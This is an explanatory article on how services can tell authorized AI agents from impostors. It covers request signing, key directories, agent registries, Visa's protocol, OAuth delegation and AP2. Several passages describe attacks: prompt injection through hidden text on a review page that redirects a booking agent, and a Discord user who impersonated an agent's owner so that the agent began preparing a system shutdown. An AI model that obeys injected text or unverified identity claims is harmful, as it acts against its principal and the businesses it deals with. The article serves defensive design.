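# Trust signals for telling authorized AI agents from impostors

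## What has to be proved when software acts for someone

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to take actions for a person or an organisation, such as buying goods, filing forms or booking rooms. Shops, banks, public offices and other services that receive an agent's requests have to decide whether somebody has really authorised it. They can use many kinds of evidence, or trust signals, including passwords, cryptographic signatures, entries in a company register and badges on a profile page. Websites have long tried to let human customers in and keep bots out, but that distinction fails for agents, which are bots that may well be acting for customers.

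Suppose a traveller tells an agent to book a hotel room for at most 400 dollars. The agent searches, picks a hotel and sends a booking request to the hotel's website. The traveller is the *principal*, the person or organisation for whom the agent acts. The *operator* is the company or person that runs the agent and holds its signing keys. It may be a large AI company, a travel start-up or, if the agent runs on a laptop at home, the traveller. The hotel is the *relying party*, which receives the request and must decide whether to accept it. Often an *issuer* is also involved. It checks a claim about one of the others, such as that the operator is a registered company, and signs a statement that the claim is true. The signed statement is a *credential*, which its holder can show to any hotel, and the act of vouching is *attestation*.

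Writers in the field vary in how they use these terms. In *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) call the relying party the "verifier", as most work on digital credentials does. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) count users, agents and services as principals. The narrower sense of "principal" suits the hotel better because it separates the software from the person who can answer for it.

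### Keys, signatures and certificates

Most of the stronger signals rest on the digital signature. The operator's computer generates a matched pair of long numbers: a private key, which the operator keeps secret, and a public key, which it can publish. From the private key and the text of a message, the software computes a short value, the signature. Anyone with the public key can then test whether that value fits that text:

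signature = Sign(private key, message)

Verify(public key, message, signature) = true or false

If the signature scheme is secure, only someone with the private key can in practice produce a signature that passes verification. Changing a single character of the message, such as the 4 in 400 dollars to a 9, makes verification fail.

A valid signature proves only that someone with the private key signed this exact text. A thief who records a signed request could send it again, unless the signed text includes a time or a one-off number that lets the recipient refuse the repeat. The signature also doesn't show whose key it was, because an impostor can generate a new key pair and publish the public key under any name.

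Certificates deal with that last problem. A certificate is an issuer's signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular name. On the web, the issuers are certificate authorities (CAs), which check that an applicant controls a domain before signing a certificate that ties the applicant's key to it. Browsers come with a list of authorities whose signatures they accept. To trust the operator's key, the hotel has to trust whichever authority signed the certificate, and some authorities have failed badly. Even a flawless domain certificate shows only that its holder controls the domain, so a swindler who buys a web address can get a valid certificate for it.

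Many agents carry a much weaker credential, such as an API key or a bearer token, which is a string of characters presented to gain access. In *Back to the Future*, a post of 27 August 2026, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) point out that these keys and tokens do not prove identity, since any person or program that gets hold of one can present it.

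### Four questions

Before it confirms the room, the hotel would like answers to four questions.

1. Which operator sent this?
2. What did the principal allow?
3. Who is legally behind the operator?
4. Is this exact action inside the permission?

*Authentication* settles the first question. The second and fourth are matters of *authorization*, and the usual evidence for them is a *mandate*, a signed permission that states what the agent may do, within what limits and until when. Much of the trouble with agents comes from treating a good answer to one question as a good answer to the rest.

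Even if a valid signature establishes that the request came from the operator's servers, the hotel has no evidence that any traveller wanted a room. The operator's software may be faulty, or an employee may be misusing it. *Delegation Rights (2026)* treats technical certification of the agent as necessary but insufficient, because delegation is valid only while the account holder continues to authorize it. The paper calls for authorization that covers one task at a time and that the account holder can withdraw.

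Suppose the hotel has a genuine mandate from the traveller for one hotel booking of up to 400 dollars, valid until Friday. The sender may have copied the mandate, and the booking may be for 520 dollars or arrive on Saturday. A harder case is when two hotels each receive a request for 300 dollars under the same mandate. Each finds the amount below the limit and accepts, so the traveller pays 600 dollars. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes the same failure in company payments, where two simultaneous requests are checked against the same balance and both go through. A hotel can therefore check everything in front of it correctly and still get the fourth question wrong, because the answer depends on what other hotels have already accepted.

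If something goes wrong and the hotel wants its money, it needs to know who is legally behind the operator. *Law at the Speed of AI (2026)* finds that current schemes generally identify the software that makes a request but not the legal person responsible for it. The agent cannot be that person because it has no legal personality. Conversely, a hotel may know the operator's registered name, address and directors without knowing whether a request came from that company or from somebody using its name.

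Permission for one step of a job also does not automatically cover the next. Zhou and Zhang stress that permission to access a document does not necessarily include permission to send it. In the traveller's case, an agent may be allowed to read a passport scan to fill in a date of birth but not to send the scan to the hotel.

This division into separate questions is fairly common. According to *SoulAuth (2026)*, the OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used login standards, treats agent identity, authentication, authorization and delegated authority as distinct problems. Blackburn and colleagues ask who stands behind an action, what authority that party granted, whether the agent may use it now, and what precise instruction is being carried out. They work for ChainIT, which sells such checks, so their view of how urgent the matter is should be discounted somewhat. Their list is still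 sensible, and the word "now" is useful because a mandate may have lapsed since it was granted.

None of the four questions concerns how well the agent does its work, and a fully authorized agent can still book the wrong weekend. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services (2026)* also distinguishes an identity credential, which establishes who is acting and with what delegated authority, from a claim about reliability, which needs its own evidence.

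### Five kinds of impostor

To the hotel, an impostor is any sender whose request appears to carry authority that it lacks. Five kinds of impostor need to be treated separately because the hotel has to ask different questions to detect them.

| Impostor | Example at the hotel | Question that can expose it |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger using a known agent's name | A script gives the name of a popular booking agent and reserves forty rooms | Which operator sent this? |
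| A real agent without the principal's permission | A genuine booking agent reserves a room that the traveller never asked for | What did the principal allow? |
| A thief with a stolen or replayed credential | Somebody copies the traveller's token out of a log file and books with it | Which operator sent this? (only if each request needs a fresh signature) |
| An authorized agent taken over by prompt injection | Hidden text on a review page makes the agent book a different room | Is this exact action inside the permission? (only if the booking breaks a limit) |
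| A fraudster with a properly issued credential | A shell company obtains valid papers as an operator and books with stolen cards | Who is legally behind the operator? (only if the issuer looked hard) |

Copying someone's name takes almost no skill. *Agents of Chaos (2026)* describes a person on the chat service Discord who changed their display name to "Chris", the name of an agent's owner. In the channel where the two had already been talking, the agent noticed that the user ID did not match and refused to comply. The same person then opened a new private channel. There the agent had no record of the earlier exchange, accepted the name and conversational tone as proof of identity, and began preparing a system shutdown. In this case a human fooled an agent, while the hotel worries about an agent fooling a business, but both involve the same flaw of accepting a label that anybody can type.

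A2A is a protocol that agents use to find and contact one another. Under it, an operator can publish an official-looking file called an "agent card", which lists the agent's name, skills and web address. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) point out in *AI Identity*, a survey of about 80 sources, that these cards are self-declared. The operator may sign the card, which shows that nobody has altered it since, but no third party confirms that its contents are true.

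Real agents without permission become very hard to spot when travellers hand over their own passwords, a practice NIST describes as already common. The hotel sees an ordinary customer login, so it cannot tell that software is making the booking or whether the traveller agreed to it. In a later dispute, neither side can show who did what. An honest agent that oversteps its permission belongs in the same row of the table. Ramil and colleagues' list of threats includes an agent that spends beyond its budget or carries on after its time is up.

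Bearer tokens are easy to steal, and NIST finds them unprotected in configuration files and logs. *Binding Biometrics with AI Agent Identifiers for Delegation of Authority (2026)* describes a subtler attack called "instance spoofing," in which the attacker takes a token that a real user issued for one job and attaches it to another job, with a different agent or user. The token itself is genuine, so a hotel that checks only the token will find nothing wrong. Requiring a fresh signature over each request stops a thief who has copied a token, but not one who has copied the private key.

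In a prompt injection attack, an attacker plants text where the agent will read it, and the agent follows the attacker's instructions instead of the traveller's. Otsuka and colleagues call this puppeteering and note that the agent's credentials stay valid throughout: the token is correctly signed, the record of which model is running still matches, and every cryptographic check passes. They argue more generally that present methods authenticate the container (a token, a certificate, a signed card) but not the content, meaning the model, its instructions and what it is about to do.

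That seems right, though how much it matters to the hotel depends on the limits in the mandate. The hotel doesn't need to know the agent's intentions if it can hold the agent to 400 dollars, one room and a set of dates. An agent that asks for a 900-dollar suite fails the fourth question whether or not it has been hijacked. But a hijacked agent that books the attacker's poor-quality flat for 390 dollars passes all four, and no check at the point of booking will catch it.

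A fraudster with valid credentials poses the opposite problem, because the cryptography is sound and the agent does exactly what its operator wants. Ramil and colleagues assume in their threat model that attackers can register valid identifiers and copy models at negligible cost. If so, a valid identifier proves very little by itself, and its value as a trust signal depends on what the issuer checked before signing.

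### How NIST frames the problem

NIST took up the subject in February 2026 with *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper inviting comment on a possible project. Its questions are grouped under identification, authentication, authorization, audit and prompt injection. They include how an agent might prove its authority for a specific action and how to tie an agent's identity to a human's. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). Despite the paper's broad title, the project concentrates on agents inside companies, where the company controls both the agent and the systems it reaches. It leaves external agents from untrusted sources, the kind the hotel has to deal with, for possible later work.

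The August post, which draws on those comments, partly addresses the hotel's problem. Fisher and Galluzzo list five bad habits: sharing credentials with agents, issuing keys that last too long, granting access that is too broad, running agents under a user's local account, and relying too heavily on human approval. Having the agent ask the traveller before every step would be an example of the last habit. People who see too many requests start to click "allow" without reading, and such approvals prove little. Fisher and Galluzzo also write that a business has little or no control over how a consumer agent identifies itself and may struggle to tell it from a human, and that travellers will keep sharing passwords until the secure method is also easy.

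NIST regards all this as an old problem on a larger scale, and expects to build on established standards for login and delegated access, though these will have to evolve. Otsuka and colleagues disagree. They argue in their survey that identity systems made for humans cannot be adapted to agents, because agents are easy to copy, often keep no memory between sessions and can behave differently on identical inputs. They call instead for a design from first principles, and name five gaps that engineering effort alone will not close: verifying intent, tracing responsibility when agents delegate to other agents, protecting an agent's identity from hijacking and cloning, overseeing agents that companies cannot observe, and paying for so much verification.

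NIST has the stronger case for the simple booking, which involves one traveller, one agent and one hotel. Otsuka and colleagues themselves rate the leading standard for identifying running software as ready for production, and they accept that OAuth, the common standard for delegated access, handles a single step of delegation like this one well. They also report an industry survey in which only 21.9% of organisations treated agents as having identities of their own and 45.6% ran them on shared API keys. That seems to reflect neglect of known remedies much more than a lack of theory. The pessimists' case gets stronger when the traveller's agent passes the job to a second agent, which passes it to a third. No production system can yet prove to the hotel at the end of such a chain which human authorized the booking. Neither camp has a way to detect a hijacked agent that stays within its limits.

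### Two tests for any signal

Two tests help in judging any signal an agent might offer. The first is how hard the signal is to fake, which depends on what an impostor would have to obtain. An impostor needs nothing to copy a display name, and needs only a log file that carelessly recorded an API key to use that key. Forging a signature requires the private key or control of the machine that uses it. To get a credential that names a registered company, the impostor must either deceive the issuer or actually register a company, which may be cheap.

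The second test is whether anyone who grants or checks the signal profits from doing the job badly. An issuer that charges for each credential earns more by approving quickly, while the losses from a bad approval fall on hotels it has never dealt with. An operator that vouches for its own agents has an interest in getting them accepted. Even the hotel may prefer not to check carefully if it keeps the revenue from a doubtful booking and a card company absorbs the loss from fraud.

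A signal can pass either test and fail the other. An unforgeable credential proves little if its issuer approves every applicant who pays. A night clerk who phones the traveller to confirm has no reason to cheat, but a cloned voice may fool the clerk.

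## Checking which operator sent a request

Every request to a website can include a line of text called the User-Agent string, which names the software that sent it. A browser sends its own name, the program that fetches pages for ChatGPT users sends "ChatGPT-User", and Anthropic's equivalent sends "Claude-User". To identify a bot, a site typically searches its logs for this name and for the network address behind the request. Some sites also give known partners a secret key to include in their requests. All three signals are still widely used, but none of them proves which operator sent a request.

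### Names, addresses and shared keys

The sender writes the User-Agent string and nobody checks it, so a script can claim to be ChatGPT-User by changing one setting. The string may also fail to identify honest agents. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, point out that an agent driving an ordinary Chromium browser may want to present itself as one so that pages display properly. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026), a study of AI search agents, found that OpenAI and Anthropic send names of their own, while xAI sends the strings of ordinary browsers, so a site cannot recognise xAI's requests from the User-Agent string.

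IP addresses, the numbers that identify machines on the internet, are much harder to fake, because the site sends its reply to the address and an impostor elsewhere never receives it. An operator can publish the list of addresses its agents use, and the hotel can then refuse any "ChatGPT-User" request from an address that isn't on the list. This works well for a large company with its own address ranges, but a travel start-up usually rents machines from a cloud provider. The provider owns the addresses and lists them as its own, the start-up lists some of them again as its agent's, and little connects the start-up's list to whoever is renting the machines today. Buying a dedicated block of addresses is slow and expensive, and the block may have a bad reputation from its previous owner. An operator whose agent runs on the traveller's own laptop has no address range to publish.

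With a shared API key, the operator and the hotel agree on a secret beforehand. This is manageable for a few hotels, but an agent that might send requests to any hotel would need a separate secret for each. If it used the same secret everywhere, any hotel could impersonate the agent to all the others.

### How often impostors borrow an agent's name

Researchers mostly measure spoofing by comparing the name in a request with the network it came from. Watanabe and Nakayashiki (2026), in *Do AI Assistants Fetch Empty Pages More?*, did this for their own website, which publishes summaries of YouTube videos, over four weeks in October and November 2026. They relied on Cloudflare, which filters and delivers traffic for many websites, to verify the senders. They then separated out the unverified requests from networks that the named company neither owns nor is known to rent.

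| Name in the request | Not verified | Not verified, and from an unlisted network |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-User | 50.6% | 1.0% |
| Claude-User | 99.8% | 13.1% |
| Perplexity-User | 100% | 99.1% |
| GPTBot | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Googlebot | 45.3% | 1.4% |

Most of the middle column is probably double counting. Unverified ChatGPT-User requests from the expected network matched the verified ones almost one for one, so Watanabe and Nakayashiki think they are probably second log entries for the same fetches. If so, requests from unlisted networks make up about 2% of the real total for that name. The method doesn't work for Perplexity-User, because nearly all the requests came from unlisted networks and nobody can tell from the logs whether Perplexity runs its agents there or other people are using its name. Most Claude-User traffic came from clouds that Anthropic uses, but anyone can rent a machine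 on the same clouds, so this doesn't prove the requests were Anthropic's. All these figures come from a single site, whose owners analysed their own logs without an outside audit.

*Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025), an academic study, found similarly low rates. It used the rule of thumb that if at least 90% of a bot's requests come from one network, the rest are probably spoofed. On an institution's websites, this flagged 33 of 9,103 Googlebot requests (0.4%) and 381 of 15,132 requests from Baiduspider, the crawler of the Chinese search engine Baidu (2.5%). The institution may already have been filtering out impostors, which would make these figures too low. DataDome, which sells bot detection and so has an incentive to report high numbers, counted 7.9 million spoofed ChatGPT-User requests in its early 2026 data, but the highest rate for any agent in that data was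 just under 2.4%, for PerplexityBot.

Where spoofing can be measured, it seems to account for a few percent of the requests that use an agent's name. Even so, a single script can reserve forty rooms at a hotel. Many sites have responded by blocking every request that uses the agent's name, which also shuts out legitimate agents.

In October 2026, Chen, Chen and Karray measured how websites respond to different User-Agent strings (*Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, 2026). Starting from a list of the 10,000 most popular domains, they fetched pages from 4,705 distinct sites as a Chrome browser and then again with only the User-Agent string changed. When the string named ChatGPT-User, 74% of sites returned the same page, 5% returned a different page and 21% refused the request. When it named Firefox, 0.5% of sites refused, and when it named an invented research bot, 5.7% did.

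They then used Anthropic's genuine fetcher, which calls from addresses that Anthropic publishes, to request 180 pages whose sites had refused their imitation Claude-User. It retrieved 77% of them. The sites blocked only 2%, and the fetcher itself declined to retrieve most of the rest. So the sites had mostly been refusing an unproven claim to be Claude rather than Claude itself. However, the test covered only one company's fetcher, which proved its identity by its address and ran different software from the imitation, so the result does not directly show that a signature would have worked as well.

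An agent whose operator has no address ranges can't prove its identity, and it currently gets into more sites by claiming to be a browser than by giving its real name. Chen and colleagues found that 61% of the refusals their program received under AI names disappeared when it called itself Chrome.

### Signing the request

Web Bot Auth is a proposal to replace the unproven name with a digital signature on each request. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has a working group for it. The current text is a draft by Meunier of Cloudflare and Major of Google. The group adopted it on 1 September 2026 as revision 00 of its own document. The draft is meant to become a standard but is not one yet, and it expires on 5 March 2027 unless a newer revision replaces it.

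Before the documents were adopted, three participants at a meeting in Montréal objected to them and wanted the group to define the problem and its use cases first, according to minutes published by the IETF (2025). One of them, Eric Rescorla, has since co-written a rival proposal, *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026), which lets a site separate wanted from unwanted bots without tying a request to a particular sender. That may be enough for a newspaper that only wants to limit how fast bots read its pages. It suits the hotel less well, because the hotel may later need to find out who made a booking.

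Suppose the traveller's agent belongs to an operator with the domain booker.example, and the hotel's site is hotel.example. Before the agent sends anything, the operator generates a key pair and puts the public key in a *key directory*, a small file at a fixed location on booker.example that anyone can fetch over an encrypted connection. Each key has an identifier, the *keyid*, which software computes from the key, so the operator cannot simply choose it.

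The agent then adds three headers, or labelled lines, to each request.

| Header | What it carries |
|---|---|
| Signature-Agent | The web address where the operator publishes its keys |
| Signature-Input | A list of the parts of the request that the signature covers, with the times of signing and expiry, the keyid and a tag naming the protocol |
| Signature | The signature value itself |

The simplest permitted version of the text the agent signs contains roughly the following. Real requests give the times as a count of seconds.

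```
site:             hotel.example
signature-agent:  booker.example
created:          10:00
expires:          13:00
keyid:            (computed from the public key)
tag:              web-bot-auth
```

The signed parts of the request, here the site name and the Signature-Agent entry, are called the *covered components*. The draft requires at least these two, though the full address of the page can replace the site name. It recommends that signatures expire within 24 hours.

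When the request arrives, the hotel's software, or a company such as Cloudflare in front of it, makes these checks:

1. It reads the three headers, and may answer with an error if it cannot make sense of them.
2. It looks at the tag, and may ignore signatures made for some other purpose.
3. It looks for the keyid among the keys it already holds for booker.example. If the key is missing, it can fetch the directory from there.
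4. It confirms that the present time falls between "created" and "expires".
5. It rebuilds the signed text from the request that actually arrived and tests the signature against it with the public key.

During the rebuilding in the last step, the software fills in the hotel's own name, so a signature that the agent made for another site fails.

The draft distinguishes three outcomes. A request is "verified" if every check passes, "invalid" if a check fails, and "unverified" if the hotel cannot get enough information to decide, for instance because booker.example is down. If the directory answers but no longer contains a key the hotel has stored, the hotel should stop accepting that key. If the directory does not answer, the hotel should keep its stored keys, because otherwise one server failure at the operator would cancel the operator's keys across the whole web.

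Fetching the directory carries a small risk because the sender chooses the address. An attacker could get the hotel's server to contact a machine inside the hotel's private network or download an enormous file. Meunier and Major therefore advise verifiers to limit the size and duration of these fetches and to refuse private addresses.

### Reusing a signature on a different request

The minimal signature ties the request to a site and a period of time, but not to what the agent is trying to do. Suppose that at 10:00 the agent loads the hotel's list of rooms, using the *method* GET, which requests a page, on the *path* /rooms. At 10:05 somebody who can read the request, perhaps from a server log or while relaying the traffic, copies its three headers into a new request. The new request uses the method POST, which submits data, on the path /bookings. Its *body*, the submitted data, contains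 a booking for forty rooms.

The hotel rebuilds the signed text and gets exactly what the agent signed, because the site, the key address and the times are unchanged. The signature therefore passes, and it will keep passing until 13:00 for any page, method or body at hotel.example. For those three hours the headers work like a bearer token, which signatures were meant to improve on.

An agent can prevent most of this by signing more of the request. Suppose it signs a genuine booking request, a POST to /bookings with a body specifying one room at 300 dollars.

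| What the signature covers | What a thief with a copy can still do until 13:00 |
|---|---|
| Site name | Send the hotel any request, including bookings and cancellations |
| Site name and method | Submit any form on the site |
| Site name, method and path | Submit a different booking |
| Site name, method, path and body digest | Submit the same booking again |

The *digest* in the last row is a short value computed from the body. The agent puts it in another header and includes that header in the signature. The hotel recomputes the digest from the body it received, and if somebody has changed 300 dollars to 900, the two values differ. The signature protects the body only if the hotel makes this comparison. The path leaves out anything after a question mark in the address, where many sites put dates and search terms, so agents have to add that part to the signature or sign the full address.

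Meunier and Major leave all of these additions optional. Most automated traffic consists of GET requests, and a compulsory digest would force every agent to hold a whole request in memory before sending it. Leaving the additions optional is reasonable for a search crawler, but it means that an agent can follow the draft exactly and still send a hotel bookings that a thief could alter. The hotel has to set a stricter rule itself. Under the draft, it can reject a request and ask the agent to sign again with more parts covered.

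Even if the signature covers the whole request, a thief who copies it can send it again and repeat the booking. A one-off number in the signed text, called a *nonce*, prevents this if the hotel remembers the numbers it has seen and rejects repeats. The draft does not require one. A hotel with several servers needs a shared record of these numbers that it checks and updates in one step. Otherwise two copies that arrive at the same moment on different servers can both get through.

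### Looking up the right key for the wrong operator

For the hotel's third check, Meunier and Major forbid storing all known keys in one table and searching it by keyid. A programmer could easily make this mistake because each keyid is unique to its key.

Suppose a swindler owns fastrooms.example and publishes a key there, as anyone can. The swindler sends the hotel a harmless request that names fastrooms.example and is signed with that key. The hotel fetches and stores the key. The swindler then sends a booking request that names booker.example as its Signature-Agent, but signs it with the fastrooms key and includes that key's keyid. The hotel looks up the keyid in its table, finds the fastrooms key and verifies the signature, so its log shows a booking from booker.example.

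The signature covers the Signature-Agent header, but this doesn't prevent the fraud because the swindler wrote the false name before signing. The operator of booker.example cannot detect the fraud or stop it. Replacing or removing keys in booker.example's directory has no effect because the hotel never contacts that directory.

The hotel can fix this by looking up the URL and key as a pair. It then checks whether it has ever obtained this key from booker.example. It has not, so it fetches booker.example's directory. The key is not there either, so the hotel cannot attribute the request to booker.example.

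At the Montréal meeting, Jonathan Hoyland noted that anyone can host anyone else's public key at their own URL. A swindler who copies booker's public key to fastrooms.example still can't sign with it, but the copy could mislead anyone who assumes that a key listed in a directory was put there by its owner. The draft recommends that the server sign its directory with every key listed in it, which requires the private keys, and include its own domain name in the signed text.

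### What the hotel knows after a valid signature

If the software makes every check correctly, the hotel knows that somebody holding a key published at booker.example signed the covered parts of the request. Meunier and Major say explicitly that a valid signature does not show who runs the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anybody authorized the request. The protocol does not identify human users, and it leaves delegation to other documents.

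An authenticated agent identity does not show that an AI model took part, either. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out that a plain script can use one, just as an automated program can use a person's valid login. This hardly matters to the hotel, which wants to know whose request it is.

The signature identifies the operator by a web address. How useful this is depends on what the hotel already knows about that address. If booker.example has sent two hundred guests who all paid, a new signed request from it is good evidence that the same party is back. Establishing this continuity is the draft's first objective. If the hotel has never seen the address before, it learns almost nothing from a valid signature, because an impostor can register booker-travel.example, publish a key and sign every request correctly. If the hotel blocks that domain, the impostor can register another, and the draft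 has no measures to prevent this. A thief with the operator's private key also passes every check, and the draft provides no revocation mechanism.

Requests can carry more than one signature. In one of the draft's examples, a user's agent works through a remote browser run by someone else. Both sign the request, and the browser's signature also covers the agent's. This shows that the browser forwarded a request bearing the agent's signature, but not that the agent authorized the browser to act for it.

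### Public lists of agents

The hotel needs outside information to judge a web address it has never seen. A companion draft, *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026), offers a standard way to publish some. An operator writes a *Signature Agent Card*, a file that can give the agent's name, contact address, purpose and User-Agent string, how many requests to expect, and whether a user or a schedule triggers it. Nearly every field is optional. A *registry* is a list of the addresses of such cards, which anyone can host, even as a text file in a public code repository.

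This is useful to a hotel that receives a thousand requests a second from an agent whose card gives a rate of ten, because the hotel has a reason to investigate and an address to write to. But the operator fills in the card, so it has the same weakness that Otsuka and colleagues found in A2A agent cards. Guerreiro and colleagues themselves warn that malicious actors may list properties that don't belong to them. The draft has no rule about who may be listed in a registry, so how far an entry can be trusted depends on how careful the registry's keeper is.

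### Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol

A payment network can keep a much stricter list. Visa (2025) launched its Trusted Agent Protocol, developed with Cloudflare, on 14 October 2025. The protocol builds on the same kind of signed request, but Visa first vets agents through its Intelligent Commerce programme, and each approved agent gets its own signing key. Merchants, or the companies that filter their traffic, check signatures against Visa's directory of approved agents.

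An approved agent can send the merchant three kinds of information:

- *Agent intent* indicates that this is a trusted agent and that it wants details of a specific product or wants to buy it.
- *Consumer recognition* indicates whether the customer already has an account with the merchant or has dealt with it before.
- *Payment information* is optional and supports whichever form of checkout the merchant prefers.

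These would show the hotel that the agent is ready to book a particular room, that the traveller belongs to the hotel's loyalty scheme, and how the traveller will pay.

Cloudflare can check requests on the merchant's behalf. According to Lohe and Allen's *Securing agentic commerce*, it confirms that the signature headers are present, finds the key, checks the times, nonce and tag, rebuilds the signed text and tests the signature. This process differs from plain Web Bot Auth in three ways. The key comes from Visa's directory instead of an address that the sender picked. The nonce is compulsory, and Cloudflare rejects a request whose nonce it has recently seen. The tag states whether the agent is browsing or paying, and because it is part of the signed text, a thief cannot use a browsing signature to make a payment.

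The signature in Lohe and Allen's example request covers the site and the path, but not the method or the body. The nonce makes this less serious, because a copy that arrives after the original fails. Somebody who holds back the original and first sends a version with a different method or body would still pass this check, although the protocol has further signatures for the customer and payment data. Visa's scheme also uses the tags "agent-browser-auth" and "agent-payer-auth", while the September IETF draft requires "web-bot-auth" and lets a site discard anything else. A hotel that implemented only the IETF draft might therefore discard signatures from agents that Visa has approved.

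An agent's signature doesn't by itself prove that the cardholder allowed the agent to act, because the operator controls the key that makes it. The merchant has only an approved operator's claim that the cardholder agreed. Evidence from the cardholder would have to come from a payment mandate. Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol* (2025), the description that accompanies its sample code, says the signature shows the merchant that the agent is legitimate and that the user has allowed it to act. The first claim is fair if "legitimate" means that Visa approved the agent, but the second goes too far if it refers to the agent's signature alone.

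Merchants also have to trust that the vetting is good. In an interview with VentureBeat at the launch, Visa's head of growth, Rubail Birwadker, did not give the criteria for approval or say whether Visa charges for it. Visa declined to say how many agents it had approved or how long vetting takes.

### Open directories and approved lists

An open directory, a public registry and an approved list can all use the same signatures. They differ in who decides which keys count.

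| | Open key directory | Public registry of cards | Approved list such as Visa's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides on entry | The operator | Whoever keeps the list | The payment network |
| What an impostor needs | Any domain name | A domain and a place on a list that the hotel reads | To get through the vetting, or to steal an approved key |
| What the hotel learns | The request comes from the same address as before | Also what the operator claims about itself | The network approved this agent |

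Open directories suit relationships that build up over time. They cost almost nothing, and a start-up on rented machines or a traveller with an agent on a laptop and a personal domain can take part on the same terms as Google. They don't help when an operator first contacts a hotel, because the hotel has no history with that operator. An approved list is most useful then, because approval from a company such as Visa can stand in for the missing history. It also discourages misbehaviour, because a swindler can replace a blocked domain in minutes but, if the vetting is real, probably can't replace a lost approval as quickly. The drawback is that the list's owner becomes a gatekeeper who decides which operators to approve.

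A hotel can sensibly use both. It might let any signed agent look at rooms, limit how fast each address can do so, and require either a good record or a listing before accepting a booking. The IETF draft allows this because it leaves all such policy to the site.

### Who signs and who verifies

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 deployed agents, found only one that signs its requests, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. Six explicitly use names like Chrome's and send requests from residential or local IP addresses to make their traffic resemble a person's. The index came out in February 2026, before the IETF group adopted its draft. The number of agents that sign has probably grown since, but outsiders can't tell by how much because Visa hasn't disclosed its count.

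There has been more progress on verifying signatures, though mostly at a few companies. Cloudflare has one programme for verified bots and another for agents that sign their requests. It also checks signatures for merchants who accept agents registered with Visa or Mastercard. Mastercard's Agent Pay also builds on Web Bot Auth and has its own directory, and American Express plans to build on Web Bot Auth too. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* describes validating the signature as the merchant's primary task, and Mastercard tells merchants to test that their systems validate signatures. In practice, many merchants will leave validation to the company that already filters their traffic.

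That would fit the way sites treat agents now. In the measurements by Chen and colleagues, Cloudflare and another delivery company, Akamai, stood in front of 49% of the sites but accounted for 75% of the refusals. Sites behind Cloudflare refused the invented research bot only 0.9% of the time and the unproven ChatGPT-User 27% of the time, which suggests a rule about AI names. Sites behind Akamai refused them 32% and 45% of the time, respectively, which looks more like general suspicion of bots. If these two companies accept signatures, an operator that signs could gain access to a large share of popular sites without persuading each one separately. Cloudflare would have several roles, however, because its employees co-wrote both the signing draft and the registry draft, and it sells the filtering that unsigned agents run into.

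## Checking what the person or company allowed

A signature on a request does not show what the traveller allowed. An agent can offer evidence of this by logging in as the traveller, presenting a token the traveller approved, or presenting a signed mandate that includes limits. Of the three, the mandate shows the most about what the traveller instructed, and the login shows almost nothing.

### Borrowed passwords and sessions

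Many travellers give the agent their password, or let it work in a browser where they have already logged in. In the browser, the agent relies on a session cookie, a string that the hotel's site sends at login so the traveller doesn't have to log in again on every page. Either way, the agent can do whatever the traveller can do on that site. It can book the room, but also spend the loyalty points, cancel next month's trip and change the email address on the account. The traveller can't limit its spending to 400 dollars, because an ordinary login has nowhere to record such a limit.

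The hotel also cannot tell that software is using the login. The FIDO Alliance (2026), the industry body behind passkeys, says it started work on new standards partly because users share credentials with agents.

### Tokens that name both the traveller and the agent

OAuth, the standard behind most "connect your account" buttons, keeps the password away from the agent. The agent sends the traveller to the hotel's own login page, where the traveller logs in, sees the permissions the agent is requesting, such as reading or making bookings, and approves them. The hotel's server then issues the agent an access token. The token expires and covers only the approved kinds of action, which OAuth calls *scopes*. The hotel can cancel it without making the traveller change passwords.

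An extension called token exchange (RFC 8693) makes the agent visible as well. The operator's software presents the traveller's token together with one of its own and receives a new token that names both parties:

```
subject:  traveller-4821
actor:    booker.example
scope:    make-bookings
expires:  Friday 18:00
```

In version 1.70 of its login software, FusionAuth added token exchange for AI agents that act for users. With such a token, the hotel's log shows that booker.example made the booking on behalf of this traveller, which a shared password can never show.

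The "make-bookings" scope is still crude, because it covers both one room at 300 dollars and forty rooms at 3,000. Another OAuth extension, Rich Authorization Requests, allows finer limits by letting a token carry structured details such as an amount and a payee, but each service has to define its own fields. The token also comes from the hotel's own server, so an agent that compares two hundred hotels would need the traveller to log in at every one where it might book.

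Designers of agent systems have not always used even the limits that OAuth offers. *Improving Google A2A Protocol* (2025) examined A2A, the protocol with the self-declared agent cards, and found too little control over how long tokens last, overly broad scopes, no strong customer authentication, and missing consent steps. It proposes using short-lived tokens with narrow scopes and explicitly asking the user for consent.

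Andrew Shikiar, who runs the FIDO Alliance, argues in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that OAuth has proved that delegated, limited and revocable authorization can work at internet scale, and that payments need an equivalent. That is a fair reading of OAuth's record, but payments are harder than most of what OAuth handles because each use of a payment permission spends money. If an agent uses the same 400-dollar permission twice, it costs the traveller another 400 dollars, whereas an agent can read a calendar twice without doing harm.

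### The five roles in AP2

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. It replaces the login at each hotel with a permission that the traveller approves once and any participating hotel can check. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, still the current version in August 2026, divides the work among five roles.

| Role | In the hotel example | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
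| Shopping agent | The traveller's booking agent | Find the room, put the order together and buy it |
| Credential provider | The traveller's digital wallet | Release a means of payment only if the agent may use it |
| Merchant | The hotel | Set the price and check that the agent may buy this room |
| Merchant payment processor | The company that handles the hotel's card payments | Check that the means of payment is for this order |
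| Trusted surface | A confirmation screen in the wallet app | Show the traveller the terms and obtain consent |

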